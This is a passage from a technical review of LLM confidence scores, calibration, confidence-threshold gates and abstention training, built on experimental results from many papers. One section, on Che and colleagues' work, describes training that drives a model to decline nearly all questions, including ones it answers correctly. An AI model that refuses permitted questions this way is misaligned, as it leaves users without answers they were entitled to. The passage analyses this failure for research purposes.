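Recalibration can produce a score close to the constant one in the opening example. For Qwen3 4B on GSM8K, isotonic regression improved the calibration of the final-number score, reducing its ECE from 0.062 to 0.019. But the recalibrated score had a Brier score of 0.059, slightly worse than the 0.058 that a constant equal to the model's accuracy would have had, so there is no sign that it separated right answers from wrong ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the recalibrated final-number score did carry some information, with a Brier score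 of 0.134 compared with 0.145 for a constant.

Fifty marked answers were often enough for isotonic regression, and they were more useful on GSMHard than on the easier sets. Calibrators learn about overconfidence from confident mistakes, and a random sample of 50 answers from Llama 3.1 8B would contain about 32 mistakes on GSMHard but only about 9 on GSM8K. Ma and colleagues suggest deliberately including more mistakes in the sample. A developer who did so would have to weight the answers to restore the true proportions of right and wrong answers, or the calibrator would underestimate the model's accuracy.

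The calibrators transferred poorly to other problems. Ma and colleagues fitted isotonic regression to the final-number score on one problem set and applied it unchanged to another. The table gives the ECE on the second set before and after applying this calibrator, and with a calibrator fitted on marks from the second set.

| Model | Fitted on | Used on | Before | After transfer | With its own marks |
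|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.064 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSMHard | GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.056 |
| Qwen3 4B | GSM8K | GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 4B | GSMHard | GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.019 |

Ma and colleagues call this transfer strongly asymmetric, because moving the calibrator from GSM8K to GSMHard improved Llama's ECE by 0.209 and the reverse worsened it by 0.189. But the ECE after transfer was similarly poor in both directions. Llama's accuracy was about 82% on GSM8K and 35% on GSMHard, so a calibrator trained on one was fitted to the wrong accuracy for the other. Transfer to GSMHard improved the ECE only because the original score was even worse calibrated there.

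A calibrator fitted to one model could fail completely on another. Temperature scaling fitted to Qwen3 4B on GSM8K raised Llama's ECE on the same problems from 0.166 to 0.824. Llama's accuracy there was also 0.824, so its confidences must have fallen almost to 0. This is probably because Qwen needed a temperature of 3.9 and Llama only 1.8, and the higher temperature spread Llama's probability over a large part of its vocabulary. But on GSMHard, isotonic regression fitted to Qwen cut Llama's ECE from 0.622 to 0.095. A developer can't tell which will happen without marking some answers from the new model.

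### Asking for a verdict in place

Standard P(True) makes the model reread the question and response in a new prompt. Ma and colleagues also tried appending the verification question to the original response, which lets the model reuse its earlier computation and process only the added words. This cut the extra tokens by 88% on average, and the saving matters most when the reasoning is long.

The in-place version had an equal or lower ECE in 10 of the 15 tests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ECE fell from 0.097 to 0.030 on GSM8K but rose from 0.333 to 0.465 on GSMHard. For Llama 3.2 3B, it was higher on all three sets. Because Llama's accuracy on GSMHard was low, the higher ECE suggests that the model rated more of its wrong answers as correct when it evaluated them in place.

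The two versions of P(True) can be equally well calibrated without both working. For Qwen3 4B, each version's ECE was within 0.02 of the error rate on every set, as it would be if the model called almost every answer true. Before replacing standard P(True) with the version that needs less compute, a developer should compare their AUROCs on the same answers.

### Benchmarks that measure both properties

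Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, reported both ranking and calibration for 21 confidence scores. They tested the scores on factual questions from TriviaQA, mathematics problems from GSM8K and programming problems. They list Monte Carlo dropout in their survey of methods but did not test it. The table compares pairs of scores on the same answers.

| Test | Score | ECE | AUROC | AURC |
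|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, TriviaQA with reasoning | MaxTokProb | 0.048 | 0.479 | 0.557 |
| | EigV | 0.131 | 0.882 | 0.276 |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K with reasoning | Perplexity | 0.057 | 0.601 | 0.142 |
| | BSDetector | 0.058 | 0.930 | 0.035 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA, answer only | Mean token entropy | 0.055 | 0.590 | 0.443 |
| | EigV | 0.269 | 0.836 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3 4B, TriviaQA, answer only | Stated probability | 0.201 | 0.731 | 0.404 |
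| | P(True) | 0.535 | 0.858 | 0.393 |

EigV samples several answers and estimates how many different meanings they contain. BSDetector combines agreement among samples with the model's own assessment of its answer. Perplexity ranks answers in the same order as the geometric mean of their token probabilities.

The first row shows the constant-score trap in real data. MaxTokProb, a score based on token probabilities, had the lowest ECE of all 21 methods on this test, yet it ranked answers slightly worse than chance. Its Brier score was 0.2500, with no measurable variation between samples of the data. A confidence of 0.5 gives a Brier score of exactly 0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong, so nearly every answer must have had a confidence of about 0.5. The ECE was small because the model was right about 45% of the time, which is close to that confidence. On GSM8K, where the smaller Qwen3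 1.7B was right about 70% of the time, the same near-constant score had an ECE of 0.205.

On GSM8K, perplexity and BSDetector had almost the same ECE, but BSDetector's AURC was about a quarter as large. An engineer who chose by ECE alone would have no reason to prefer BSDetector. In the last pair, P(True) had the best AUROC and AURC of the 16 scores tested but the third-worst ECE, so choosing by ECE would have ruled out the best score for a gate.

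Some of these calibration errors are weak evidence about the scores themselves. An entropy or a count of meanings isn't a probability, so researchers have to convert it to a scale from 0 to 1 before calculating its ECE. Their choice of conversion affects the ECE but not the AUROC.

Ou and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate and their scores showed less uncertainty, and concluded that larger models tend to be better calibrated. But uncertainty can fall by more than the gain in accuracy justifies. On TriviaQA answers given without reasoning, P(True) was much better at ranking right answers above wrong ones for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 than for the 1.7-billion-parameter version (AUROC of 0.858 versus 0.650), but it was no better calibrated (ECE of 0.535 versus 0.507).

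### Estimates made during the reasoning

Good calibration and good separation of right from wrong also failed to coincide in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Song, Li and Liu, 2026), which estimates a model's chance of success while it is still reasoning. The method assumes that the reasoning is in either a reliable or an unreliable state and may switch at each step. It updates the probability of the reliable state as new evidence appears in the text. Suppose this probability is 0.40, and the next passage contains a kind of phrase that is three times as common in the reliable state. The odds then triple from 0.67 to 2, which raises the probability to 0.67.

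When the evidence was a single number, such as token entropy, this method had a better Brier score than a moving average in all nine tests, but a lower AUROC than the best simple baseline in eight of them. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, its Brier score was better by 0.182 and its AUROC was lower by 0.107. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because Song and colleagues compared the Brier scores with one moving average and the AUROCs with the strongest of several baselines. On Brier score, a recalibrated version of the last score was a stronger baseline than the moving average.

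Ranking improved when the method used a different kind of evidence. Song and colleagues used fixed rules to detect passages in which the model corrected itself, expressed uncertainty or committed to an answer. On the hardest problems in MATH-500, a set of competition problems, these markers raised AUROC by 0.110 over the best simple baseline and by 0.069 over a classifier that had access to the same information. The markers didn't help on AIME.

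The evidence built up gradually, as in Ma and colleagues' curves. On the same hard problems, the AUROC of a version that combined the markers with a numerical score rose from 0.500 after 5% of the reasoning to 0.733 after 75% and 0.786 at the end. The numerical score alone had an AUROC of 0.503 at the end.

Song and colleagues warn against using these estimates alone as a safety gate. In their results on a set of olympiad problems, stopping unpromising attempts early saved about half of the computation that would have gone into wrong answers, but it also stopped about half of the attempts that would have succeeded.

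### Which uses need which property

If a reviewer can check 100 answers a day, the system only has to find the 100 most doubtful, which requires good separation but not calibration. The same is true of a gate that must answer a fixed share of questions. A gate with a target error rate also needs a set of answers marked right or wrong to place its threshold. With that set, the exact confidence values don't matter as long as the questions stay similar.

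Calibration is necessary when the threshold depends on how harmful an error would be. A system might require a confidence of 0.95 for a question about drug doses and 0.50 for a film recommendation, and the scores must match actual accuracy at both levels. Calibration is also necessary when a system chooses between two models, because it has to compare their chances of success, and when a user sees the score and decides whether to rely on the answer.

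A low ECE is not enough when a gate releases only answers above a confidence threshold, because the ECE also averages over answers that the gate would never release. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers have a confidence of 0.95 but only 75% of them are right, and that the other 950 have lower confidences and are perfectly calibrated. The ECE is 0.01. A gate with a threshold of 0.90 releases only those 50 answers, and a quarter of them are wrong. The largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin would reveal this, but a bin with two or three answers can produce a large gap by chance. A developer should instead check the accuracy of the answers just above the intended threshold, using enough graded answers to measure it.

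A constant score can still predict how many errors a batch of answers will contain, because that requires only the average confidence to be right. If 60% of answers are correct, a score of 0.60 for every answer correctly predicts 400 errors in 1,000. For a gate, which has to separate right answers from wrong ones, it makes sense to compare scores by AUROC or AURC first and then recalibrate the best one.

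## Whether any of these signals catches confident errors

The hardest case for any gate is a wrong answer that the model gives with high confidence and repeats every time. Its token probabilities are close to 1, repeated samples agree on it, and dropout passes barely vary, as they would for a right answer the model knows well.

A signal can have a good AUROC and still miss confident errors. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and 300 of its answers share the highest score, 30 of them wrong. Even if the score ranked all the other right answers above the other wrong ones, the lowest possible error rate among released answers would be 4.1%, from releasing those 300 answers and the other 430 right ones. The AUROC would be 0.92, but an engineer who needed an error rate below 2% could not release any answers.

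*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found errors with high probability and low semantic entropy even on questions where the model had the correct knowledge, so teaching models more facts would not remove them all. *HACK* (2025), a follow-up, found more of these errors in Mistral models at a sampling temperature of 0.5 than at 1. This is expected because less randomness produces fewer of the alternative answers that would indicate doubt.

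### Confident errors after post-training

Post-training teaches a text-predicting base model to follow instructions. It usually starts with fine-tuning on example replies, then trains the model to produce replies that people or automatic checks rate highly. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95.

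Every post-trained model made at least ten times as many confident errors as its base model. But it also gave more confident correct answers, so the share of confident answers that were wrong is more relevant to a gate than the number of confident errors.

| Model | Base: confident answers | Base: share wrong | Post-trained: confident answers | Post-trained: share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2,475 | 3.9% | 5,499 | 24.8% |
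| Qwen3 8B | 1,935 | 2.6% | 6,908 | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,444 | 2.6% | 5,592 | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 1,746 | 3.2% | 5,326 | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2,831 | 3.7% | 8,788 | 23.5% |

After post-training, a gate with a threshold of 0.95 would release two to four times as many answers, and their error rate would be three to ten times as high. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 493 were wrong, so strict marking doesn't explain the higher error rate.

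Tülu 3 is a version of Llama 3.1 8B with public checkpoints for each stage of training. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose gradually, from 4% in the base model to 8% after fine-tuning on examples, 12% after preference training and 13% after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Answers stayed about three tokens long throughout, so changes in length don't explain the trend.

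Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase in confident errors to the changed weights, but the prompt played a larger role in their own test. When they removed the chat formatting, Mistral's confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864. The base model made 63, so about half of the increase remained. The share that remained was 34% for Qwen3 8B and 15% for Llama 3 8B.

The published counts also disagree. Qwen3 8B's confident errors rise from 50 to 1,768 in one table and from 92 to 924 in another. Mistral's accuracy falls from 52% to 42% in the first table, but its implied accuracy in the second rises from 36% to 48%. Both tables show a large increase in confident errors, but the size of that increase is uncertain.

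### Five hundred errors against five hundred right answers

Huang and colleagues tested whether any score could still identify these errors, using 500 confident errors and 500 confident correct answers from each of two post-trained models. The table gives the AUROC.

| Score | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the final layer's token probabilities | 0.686 | 0.732 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.661 | 0.723 |
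| Lead of the top logit over the second | 0.609 | 0.697 |
| Layer at which the top token settles | 0.608 | 0.499 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.535 | 0.516 |

The best score comes from the final layer's probabilities, which are the model's output, so it isn't really an internal signal. The plain probability did almost as well, even though it was already above 0.95 for every answer.

Huang and colleagues then ranked all the confident answers by this entropy and withheld the most doubtful fifth. Accuracy on the remaining answers rose from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen. A score that ranked every wrong answer as more doubtful than every right one would have raised both to more than 92%. For Mistral, about 1,100 answers were withheld, of which roughly 420 were wrong and 690 right.

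The near-chance result for agreement is less certain. For Qwen, the same table gives a false alarm rate of zero when agreement catches 95% of the errors. That would require an AUROC of at least 0.95, so either the false alarm rate or the near-chance AUROC must be wrong. In a related analysis, Huang and colleagues used only errors that recurred across at least five samples. If they selected these 500 in the same way, agreement was bound to fail.

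They also tested prompts, self-correction, sampling and other remedies, and found that none removed more than 8.3% of confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the right answers. That result depends largely on the 97% requirement. With a looser entropy threshold, the gate withheld 42% of Mistral's confident errors and kept 83.5% of the right answers. In a typical batch of 300 right and 100 wrong confident answers, it would withhold 42 errors and about 50 right answers. Under the rule in the first section, this trade-off is worthwhile when τ is above 0.54.

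### When samples agree on the wrong answer

Other experiments also suggest that agreement between samples is an unreliable signal when errors repeat, but not for errors in general. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a test by Tan and colleagues in which semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 on those that didn't. The second figure follows almost directly from how the errors were selected, because an error that never varies has the lowest possible entropy.

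Althoubi's experiment suggests that written reasoning makes a model more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Qwen3 can run with or without reasoning on the same weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the chance rose from 0.30 to 0.49, while the AUROC of agreement fell slightly, from 0.96 to 0.94. Reasoning also reduced the number of questions the model mostly got wrong, so the overall effect on majority voting was small.

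*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) also found sampling useful in an audit of Apple's on-device model. The model's stated confidence averaged about 99%, and a classifier that used only features visible to the user could barely tell confident errors from correct answers (AUROC of 0.55). Checking agreement among five samples beat the best single-answer score by 0.194 in AUROC on factual questions and by 0.108 on mathematics.

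Asking a model to rate each step as it reasons may not expose its errors either. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) examined 2,017 reasoning errors by four open models and found that none detected its own mistakes. Inserting a 10% confidence rating at the faulty step, instead of a 95% one, raised the correction rate by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. But inserting low confidence after a correct step lowered the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points, so the method needs some other way to find the error first.

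### The proposed mechanism in two models

Huang and colleagues blame preference training in particular. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of replies and minimises

−ln σ(m),

where m measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred reply and away from the other one. The loss keeps falling as m rises, so training always pushes the two replies further apart. On an obscure question, they argue, the model has no knowledge to counter this push, and one token's lead grows until the answer looks certain.

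We can infer the direction of the effect from this argument, but not its size. The push is proportional to σ(−m), which is 0.5 when m is 0, 0.12 when m is 2 and 0.02 when m is 4. In Tülu 3, confident errors had also quadrupled before preference training began. Huang and colleagues found that the top token's lead stays near zero through most of Mistral's layers and passes 4 logits in the last few, but confident right answers follow the same path, so this pattern doesn't distinguish them from confident errors.

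In a more direct test, Huang and colleagues ran DPO on the post-trained Mistral for ten passes through the data. The model made 1,615 confident errors before this training, 1,630 after the first pass and 2,409 after the eighth. The count then fell to 2,137 after the tenth, although the top token's lead was still growing. With a cap on m, the count after the eighth pass was 1,559, or 35% lower. This is good evidence that prolonged preference training can create confident errors. The capped count was close to the count before training, so the cap mainly prevented new errors.

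In Qwen3 8B, by contrast, DPO caused no runaway growth in the top token's lead, and the cap made no real difference. Yet Qwen's original post-training had increased its confident errors at least tenfold. The proposed mechanism therefore explains what happened to Mistral under long training, but not Qwen's confident errors.

### Entropy at strict error limits

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested whether gates meet a stated error limit. They used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exams). Many of Qwen3 4B's answers on TriviaQA had a semantic entropy of zero. These included both right answers and errors, which no entropy threshold can separate.

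Their remedy is a logistic regression that combines semantic entropy with a probe. The probe uses the model's activations just before it starts to answer, so it estimates whether the model will get the question right without access to the answer. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.844 for semantic entropy, 0.888 for the probe and 0.910 for the combination. For Llama 3.2 3B, adding the probe lowered the AUROC from 0.884 to 0.863.

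To test error limits, Phillips and colleagues set a threshold for each target error rate between 5% and 30% on one group of questions, then measured the actual error rate on another. The table gives the average gap between the target and actual rates, first for semantic entropy alone and then with the probe added.

| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.041 → 0.049 | 0.073 → 0.095 | 0.332 → 0.414 |
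| Qwen3 4B | 0.045 → 0.077 | 0.197 → 0.389 | 0.598 → 0.374 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.215 → 0.057 | 0.094 → 0.079 | 0.519 → 0.657 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.036 → 0.029 | 0.071 → 0.061 | 0.196 → 0.532 |

The probe reduced the gap in only five of the 12 cases. Alongside the average token likelihood, it reduced the gap in eight. Phillips and colleagues illustrate the benefit with Ministral on BioASQ, where the entropy-based scores could not get the error rate below 15% while the model still answered a useful share of questions. Adding the probe there cut the gap from 0.187 to 0.070 for likelihood, but only from 0.071 to 0.061 for semantic entropy.

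The largest gaps don't necessarily mean that a gate released many errors. When a gate withheld every answer, Phillips and colleagues used the model's overall error rate as the gate's. Gemma got only 17% of the MedicalQA questions right, and 0.657 is about the gap this rule gives a gate that never answers. Such a gate is useless, but it releases no errors. Each test group also had only 150 questions, so if a gate answers half of them, a single error changes its error rate by 1.3 points.

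### A cough detector with misplaced confidence

In an extreme example from outside language, Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026, *SECURE-AI*) ran a cough-detection classifier 20 times with dropout on each recording. The average entropy was 0.451 on wrong predictions and 0.571 on right ones, so the classifier appeared more certain when it was wrong. Keeping only the half of predictions with the lowest entropy reduced accuracy from 78.2% to 60.4%. In a sample of false alarms, 61% were speech, often people counting or saying letters, which the classifier confidently mistook for coughs.

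A reversal this large is hard to reconcile with another of their results. They report that the average over dropout passes closely tracked the ordinary prediction and that temperature-scaled confidence did help to select accurate predictions. With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change which predictions are most confident, so both methods should have kept nearly the same recordings.

A different score did separate real coughs from false alarms, with an AUROC of 0.86. It measured how far a recording's activations were from those of correctly detected coughs. But a threshold chosen on one half of the data failed on the other half, where the share of coughs detected fell from 71% to 21%. The team had used the same coughs to define the reference point and to choose the threshold, which made typical distances look too small.

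### Looking beyond the output

Supporters of learned signals argue that activations or written reasoning may reveal an error that the final probabilities hide. Huang and colleagues' own probes offer some support. Trained on 2,000 confident right answers and 2,000 confident errors, they reached AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.81 in the middle and late layers of Mistral models, compared with 0.69 for output entropy. The probes may have done this partly by picking up on the type of question. PopQA supplied about 72% of Mistral's confident errors but only 50% of its confident right answers, so if the sample kept those proportions, a probe that only recognised the dataset would reach an AUROC of 0.61.

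*VERDI* looks for errors in the written reasoning of models that judge whether a claim matches its evidence. In one call, the judge lists the claims, checks each one and gives a verdict. Software then measures how many steps agree with the verdict, how one-sided the evidence is and whether quotations appear in the source. A logistic regression combines these measurements with simple features such as length and the number of negations. For GPT-4.1 mini, this gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.91 on three public datasets. The answer's token probability was almost always above 0.999, and its AUROC was 0.37 to 0.52.

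On FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, the reasoning steps disagreed with the verdict in 43% of the errors and largely agreed with it in 59% (the two groups evidently overlap slightly). Disagreement alone had an AUROC of only 0.53, so it must also have been common when the verdict was right. Counting negations gave 0.72, which suggests that much of the method's success on FEVER came from simpler features.

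The measure also treats some sound reasoning as contradictory. For example, a text with two supported claims and one invented claim should fail, but the measure counts the two supported claims against that verdict. It worked better on a private set of checks on claims about job applicants, where average agreement between steps and verdict was 0.925 for right verdicts and 0.685 for wrong ones.

A probe may also learn to predict whether the model would label an answer correct, instead of whether the answer is correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this with wrong answers that a model labelled correct when asked and right answers that it labelled wrong. Lu took the average difference in activations between right and wrong answers in one subject, either mathematics or films, and used it to rank answers in the other. In each of eight tests,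 across four models, the wrong answer ranked above the right one between 57% and 87% of the time. These were simple linear probes on deliberately selected cases, so a calibrator that fine-tunes the model might do better. Still, the result suggests that a probe can fail on the same errors that self-verification misses.

Evidence from outside the model avoids this problem. Hamidieh and colleagues found that when a model's own samples agreed closely, other models disagreed with it more on wrong answers than on right ones. This helps only when the models don't share a misconception. A gate could also compare an answer with a reliable document. It should do this separately from generating the answer, because when Huang and colleagues gave Mistral the correct facts along with questions it had confidently got wrong, it still got about a third of them wrong.

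### What would show a real ceiling

Huang and colleagues describe their modest gains as a hard ceiling, which would mean that no score computed from the model could do better. But their own probes had a higher AUROC than the scores behind those gains.

Althoubi derives one such limit for multiple-choice questions. A lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one, so no score can separate them. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction K of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, with a chance c of being right. If its accuracy is a, then K = (a − c)/(1 − c), and the highest possible AUROC is

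K/a + (1 − K)c/(2a).

Gemma 3 12B answered 38.6% of a set of four-option science questions correctly, which gives K = 0.18 and a ceiling of 0.735. Agreement among its samples reached 0.605. However, the formula for the ceiling assumes that every error is a random guess, so it doesn't account for confident errors.

No comparable proof exists for confident errors, so evidence would have to come from experiments. Researchers could collect several thousand confident errors and confident right answers, selected without using agreement between samples, and match the two groups by subject and obscurity. They would train several kinds of calibrator, including fine-tuned ones, on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 marked answers and test them on new subjects. Lu's endorsed errors and rejected right answers should form a separate test. If every calibrator levelled off at about the same AUROC, while another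 model or a search of reliable documents distinguished the same errors from the right answers well, the limit would probably come from the information inside the model.

The experiment should also measure error rates at strict limits, which takes many answers. If a gate released 300 answers without an error, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence only that its true error rate was below about 1%.

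## Whether abstention should be set by a threshold or trained into the model

Instead of adding a gate, a developer can use abstention training, which teaches the model to write "I don't know" when it would probably be wrong. A developer can move a gate's threshold at any time, so one model can serve uses with different tolerances for error. Supporters of abstention training argue that it can lower the error rate further than a gate, because it may also teach the model to answer better. But most models trained this way have a single answer rate, and changing it requires retraining.

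### Risk at equal coverage

Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches at matched coverage. If a trained model answered 73% of the questions, they set the gate's threshold to release 73% of answers too, and compared the error rates. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions from TriviaQA, PopQA and Natural Questions. The models reasoned in writing and had no documents to consult.

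Their main trained abstainer was TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and, in its standard form, 0 for "I don't know". At a fixed coverage c, such a model can have a lower risk than a gate for only two reasons. It can turn wrong answers into right ones, or it can choose better which questions to leave unanswered. Zhang and colleagues separate the two exactly:

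risk = r₀/c − A − W(1 − c)/c.

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. A is the number of errors training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, as a share of the questions answered. W is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, c was 72.7% and the published figures imply an r₀ of 39.8%, so r₀/c is 54.7%. TruthRL's A lowers the risk by 6.1 points, and its W of 86.2% lowers it by a further 32.4 points, to 16.2%. A gate using semantic entropy had a slightly higher W, 86.8%, but its A was 0 because it never changes an answer, and its risk was 22.1%.

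The other combinations of model and question set gave similar results. On average, 59.5% of the answers withheld by the plain log probability gate were wrong, compared with 74.8% for P(True) and 84.6% for semantic entropy. TruthRL's figure was 84.3%. Its A was positive in all nine combinations and averaged 5.1 points. TruthRL therefore beat the best gate because it answered better, and it was no better at choosing when to abstain.

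The 59.5% is poor, because withholding answers at random would have given about 55%. The log probability covered only the final answer, which followed written reasoning, and this puts logit confidence at a disadvantage, as explained earlier. Semantic entropy did far better but needed ten extra samples per question.

### Training for accuracy, then gating

If better answers explain the difference, a developer could train the model for accuracy alone and add a gate afterwards. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. They then gated the trained model with either semantic entropy or a probe, a logistic regression on the model's activations at the end of each response.

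They also added two more trained abstainers. R-Tuning fine-tunes a model to follow each answer with "I am sure" or "I am unsure", and UCPO uses reinforcement learning and adjusts the value of abstaining during training. The table gives the average risk over the nine combinations, with every gate set to match the abstainer's coverage. The TruthRL row is an average over three versions with different rewards for abstaining.

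| Trained abstainer | Its own risk | Original model with probe | Accuracy-trained model with semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 27.4% | 31.4% | 27.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

Training a model for accuracy and then gating its answers with a probe gave a mean risk 1.5 to 9.4 points lower than training it to abstain. The larger gaps were against R-Tuning and UCPO, which are weak competitors because they also did worse than a gate on the original model. The advantage over TruthRL came entirely from Qwen3 8B, where risk was 5.0 points lower; on the other two models it was 0.3 points higher on average. The evidence supports a rough tie with TruthRL on errors, but the gate's threshold remains adjustable.

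Training for accuracy raised the share of right answers by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but it often made the model's own confidence signals less reliable. In Llama, log probability, P(True) and semantic entropy all became much worse at ranking answers on some question sets. The probe still worked well because Zhang and colleagues refitted it to the trained model's activations. A developer who trains a model further should therefore refit its calibrator.

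A confidence threshold can also be applied to a model already trained to abstain. Zhang and colleagues added a probe to Qwen3 8B trained with TruthRL, and at low coverage this sometimes beat adding a probe to the model trained for accuracy. But the probe could only withhold more answers, so it could not recover an answer to a question the model had already declined.

### Why the answer rate is hard to move

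Changing the reward for abstention gave little control over how often TruthRL answered. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of the nine combinations. In a separate test on Qwen2.5 7B, a reward of −1 gave abstaining the same reward as an error, and the model answered almost everything. Raising the reward to −0.9 reduced coverage abruptly, and raising it further changed coverage little.

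*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan et al., 2026) explains how training can push a model towards refusing every question. Suppose the model answers with probability σ(v), where σ is the logistic function. Each training step changes v in proportion to σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), which is 0.25 at v = 0 but only 0.007 at v = −5. If most training questions are too hard, penalties for wrong answers push v down, and because all questions share the same parameters, v falls on easy ones too. The model then answers so rarely that it gets almost no training signal to start answering again. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but the same small factor weakens that penalty too. The average reward rises towards zero as the model stops losing points, so the failure looks like progress.

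Che and colleagues produced this collapse in Qwen2.5 1.5B. On 500 questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. The median probability of answering stayed at 1.000 when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions. A 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed, then recovered after more than 6,000 steps. They chose training questions on which answering everything would lose points, so an easier mixture may not cause a collapse. TruthRL did not lead to total refusal in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where its coverage ranged from 19% to 92%.

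Their remedy is to train the model to answer every question and report a confidence, and to decide when to abstain by applying a threshold to that confidence only when the model is in use. The reward combines correctness with the Brier score. Correctness has to carry more weight, because otherwise a model with a 30% chance of being right could earn a higher reward by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0.

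### Putting the target in the prompt

Another way to make a trained abstainer adjustable is to state the required confidence in the prompt and train the model to follow it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this and found that refusals hardly changed with the stated threshold. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that separate models trained for different error penalties outperformed one adjustable model.

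*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a common training step. The software samples several responses to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The division removes information about the size of the penalty for an error. If six of eight responses are right and two are wrong, the right ones score 0.58 each and the wrong ones −1.73, whether the penalty was 1 point or 9.

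He and colleagues dropped the division and scaled down the rewards at high targets to keep training stable. With these changes, raising the accuracy requested in the prompt from 10% to 90% increased their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and its accuracy on answered questions from about 68% to 81%, averaged over eight benchmarks.

This result contradicts the claim that abstention training must produce a fixed answer rate. But the model missed the 90% target by 9 points. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions, even a 30-billion-parameter model fell short of its targets by an average of 37 points. He and colleagues also compared that model with one trained to report its confidence, using a separate threshold to decide when to abstain. The two had similar risk at the same coverage, so training the model to make that decision itself did not make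 it noticeably more accurate.

### A test at new thresholds

Terven and colleagues compared trained abstention with a learned gate on Qwen3 14B. They trained the model with reinforcement learning in four ways, with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 stated in the prompt, and tested it at 0.65 and 0.85. For the gate, they left the answering model unchanged and trained an adapter to judge 8,000 of its answers as true or false. They then recalibrated the adapter's score on 500 more questions. The baseline was the original model's P(True), recalibrated the same way.

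The score is the average value per question under the cost rule from the first section, so a system that never answers gets 0. Each score in the table is an average over both thresholds and, for trained systems, over three training runs.

| System | TriviaQA score | Coverage | Risk | Natural Questions score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four trained abstainers | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 |
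| Recalibrated P(True) | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 |
| Learned gate | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the learned gate released more answers than recalibrated P(True) and made fewer errors. Almost all of the extra coverage came at the 0.85 threshold, where P(True) released two of 2,000 answers (0.1%) and the learned gate released 20.9%. At 0.65, the two had almost the same coverage, but risk was 16.2% with the learned gate and 23.0% with P(True).

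The trained abstainers barely responded to the stated threshold. In the best of them, raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage by only 2 points. The differences between the four training methods varied too much to establish that any of them helped. This is weak evidence against abstention training in general, because each run used only 504 questions, while the learned gate used 2,000.

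Terven and colleagues transferred the gate to Natural Questions without recalibrating it, and no system did better there than abstaining on every question, which scores 0. Strict marking explains part of this. In a check of 150 responses from both sets, 40 of the 62 marked as errors were actually right. Correcting those marks raised the learned gate's score on Natural Questions to −0.004, still below 0.

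### A threshold with a guarantee

An external gate also lets a developer choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes the procedure. The developer marks each answer in a calibration set as correct or incorrect, then counts the errors among the answers that a given threshold would accept. The observed error rate could be low by luck, so the developer calculates an upper confidence bound on the true error rate and uses the threshold only if that bound is no higher than the target.

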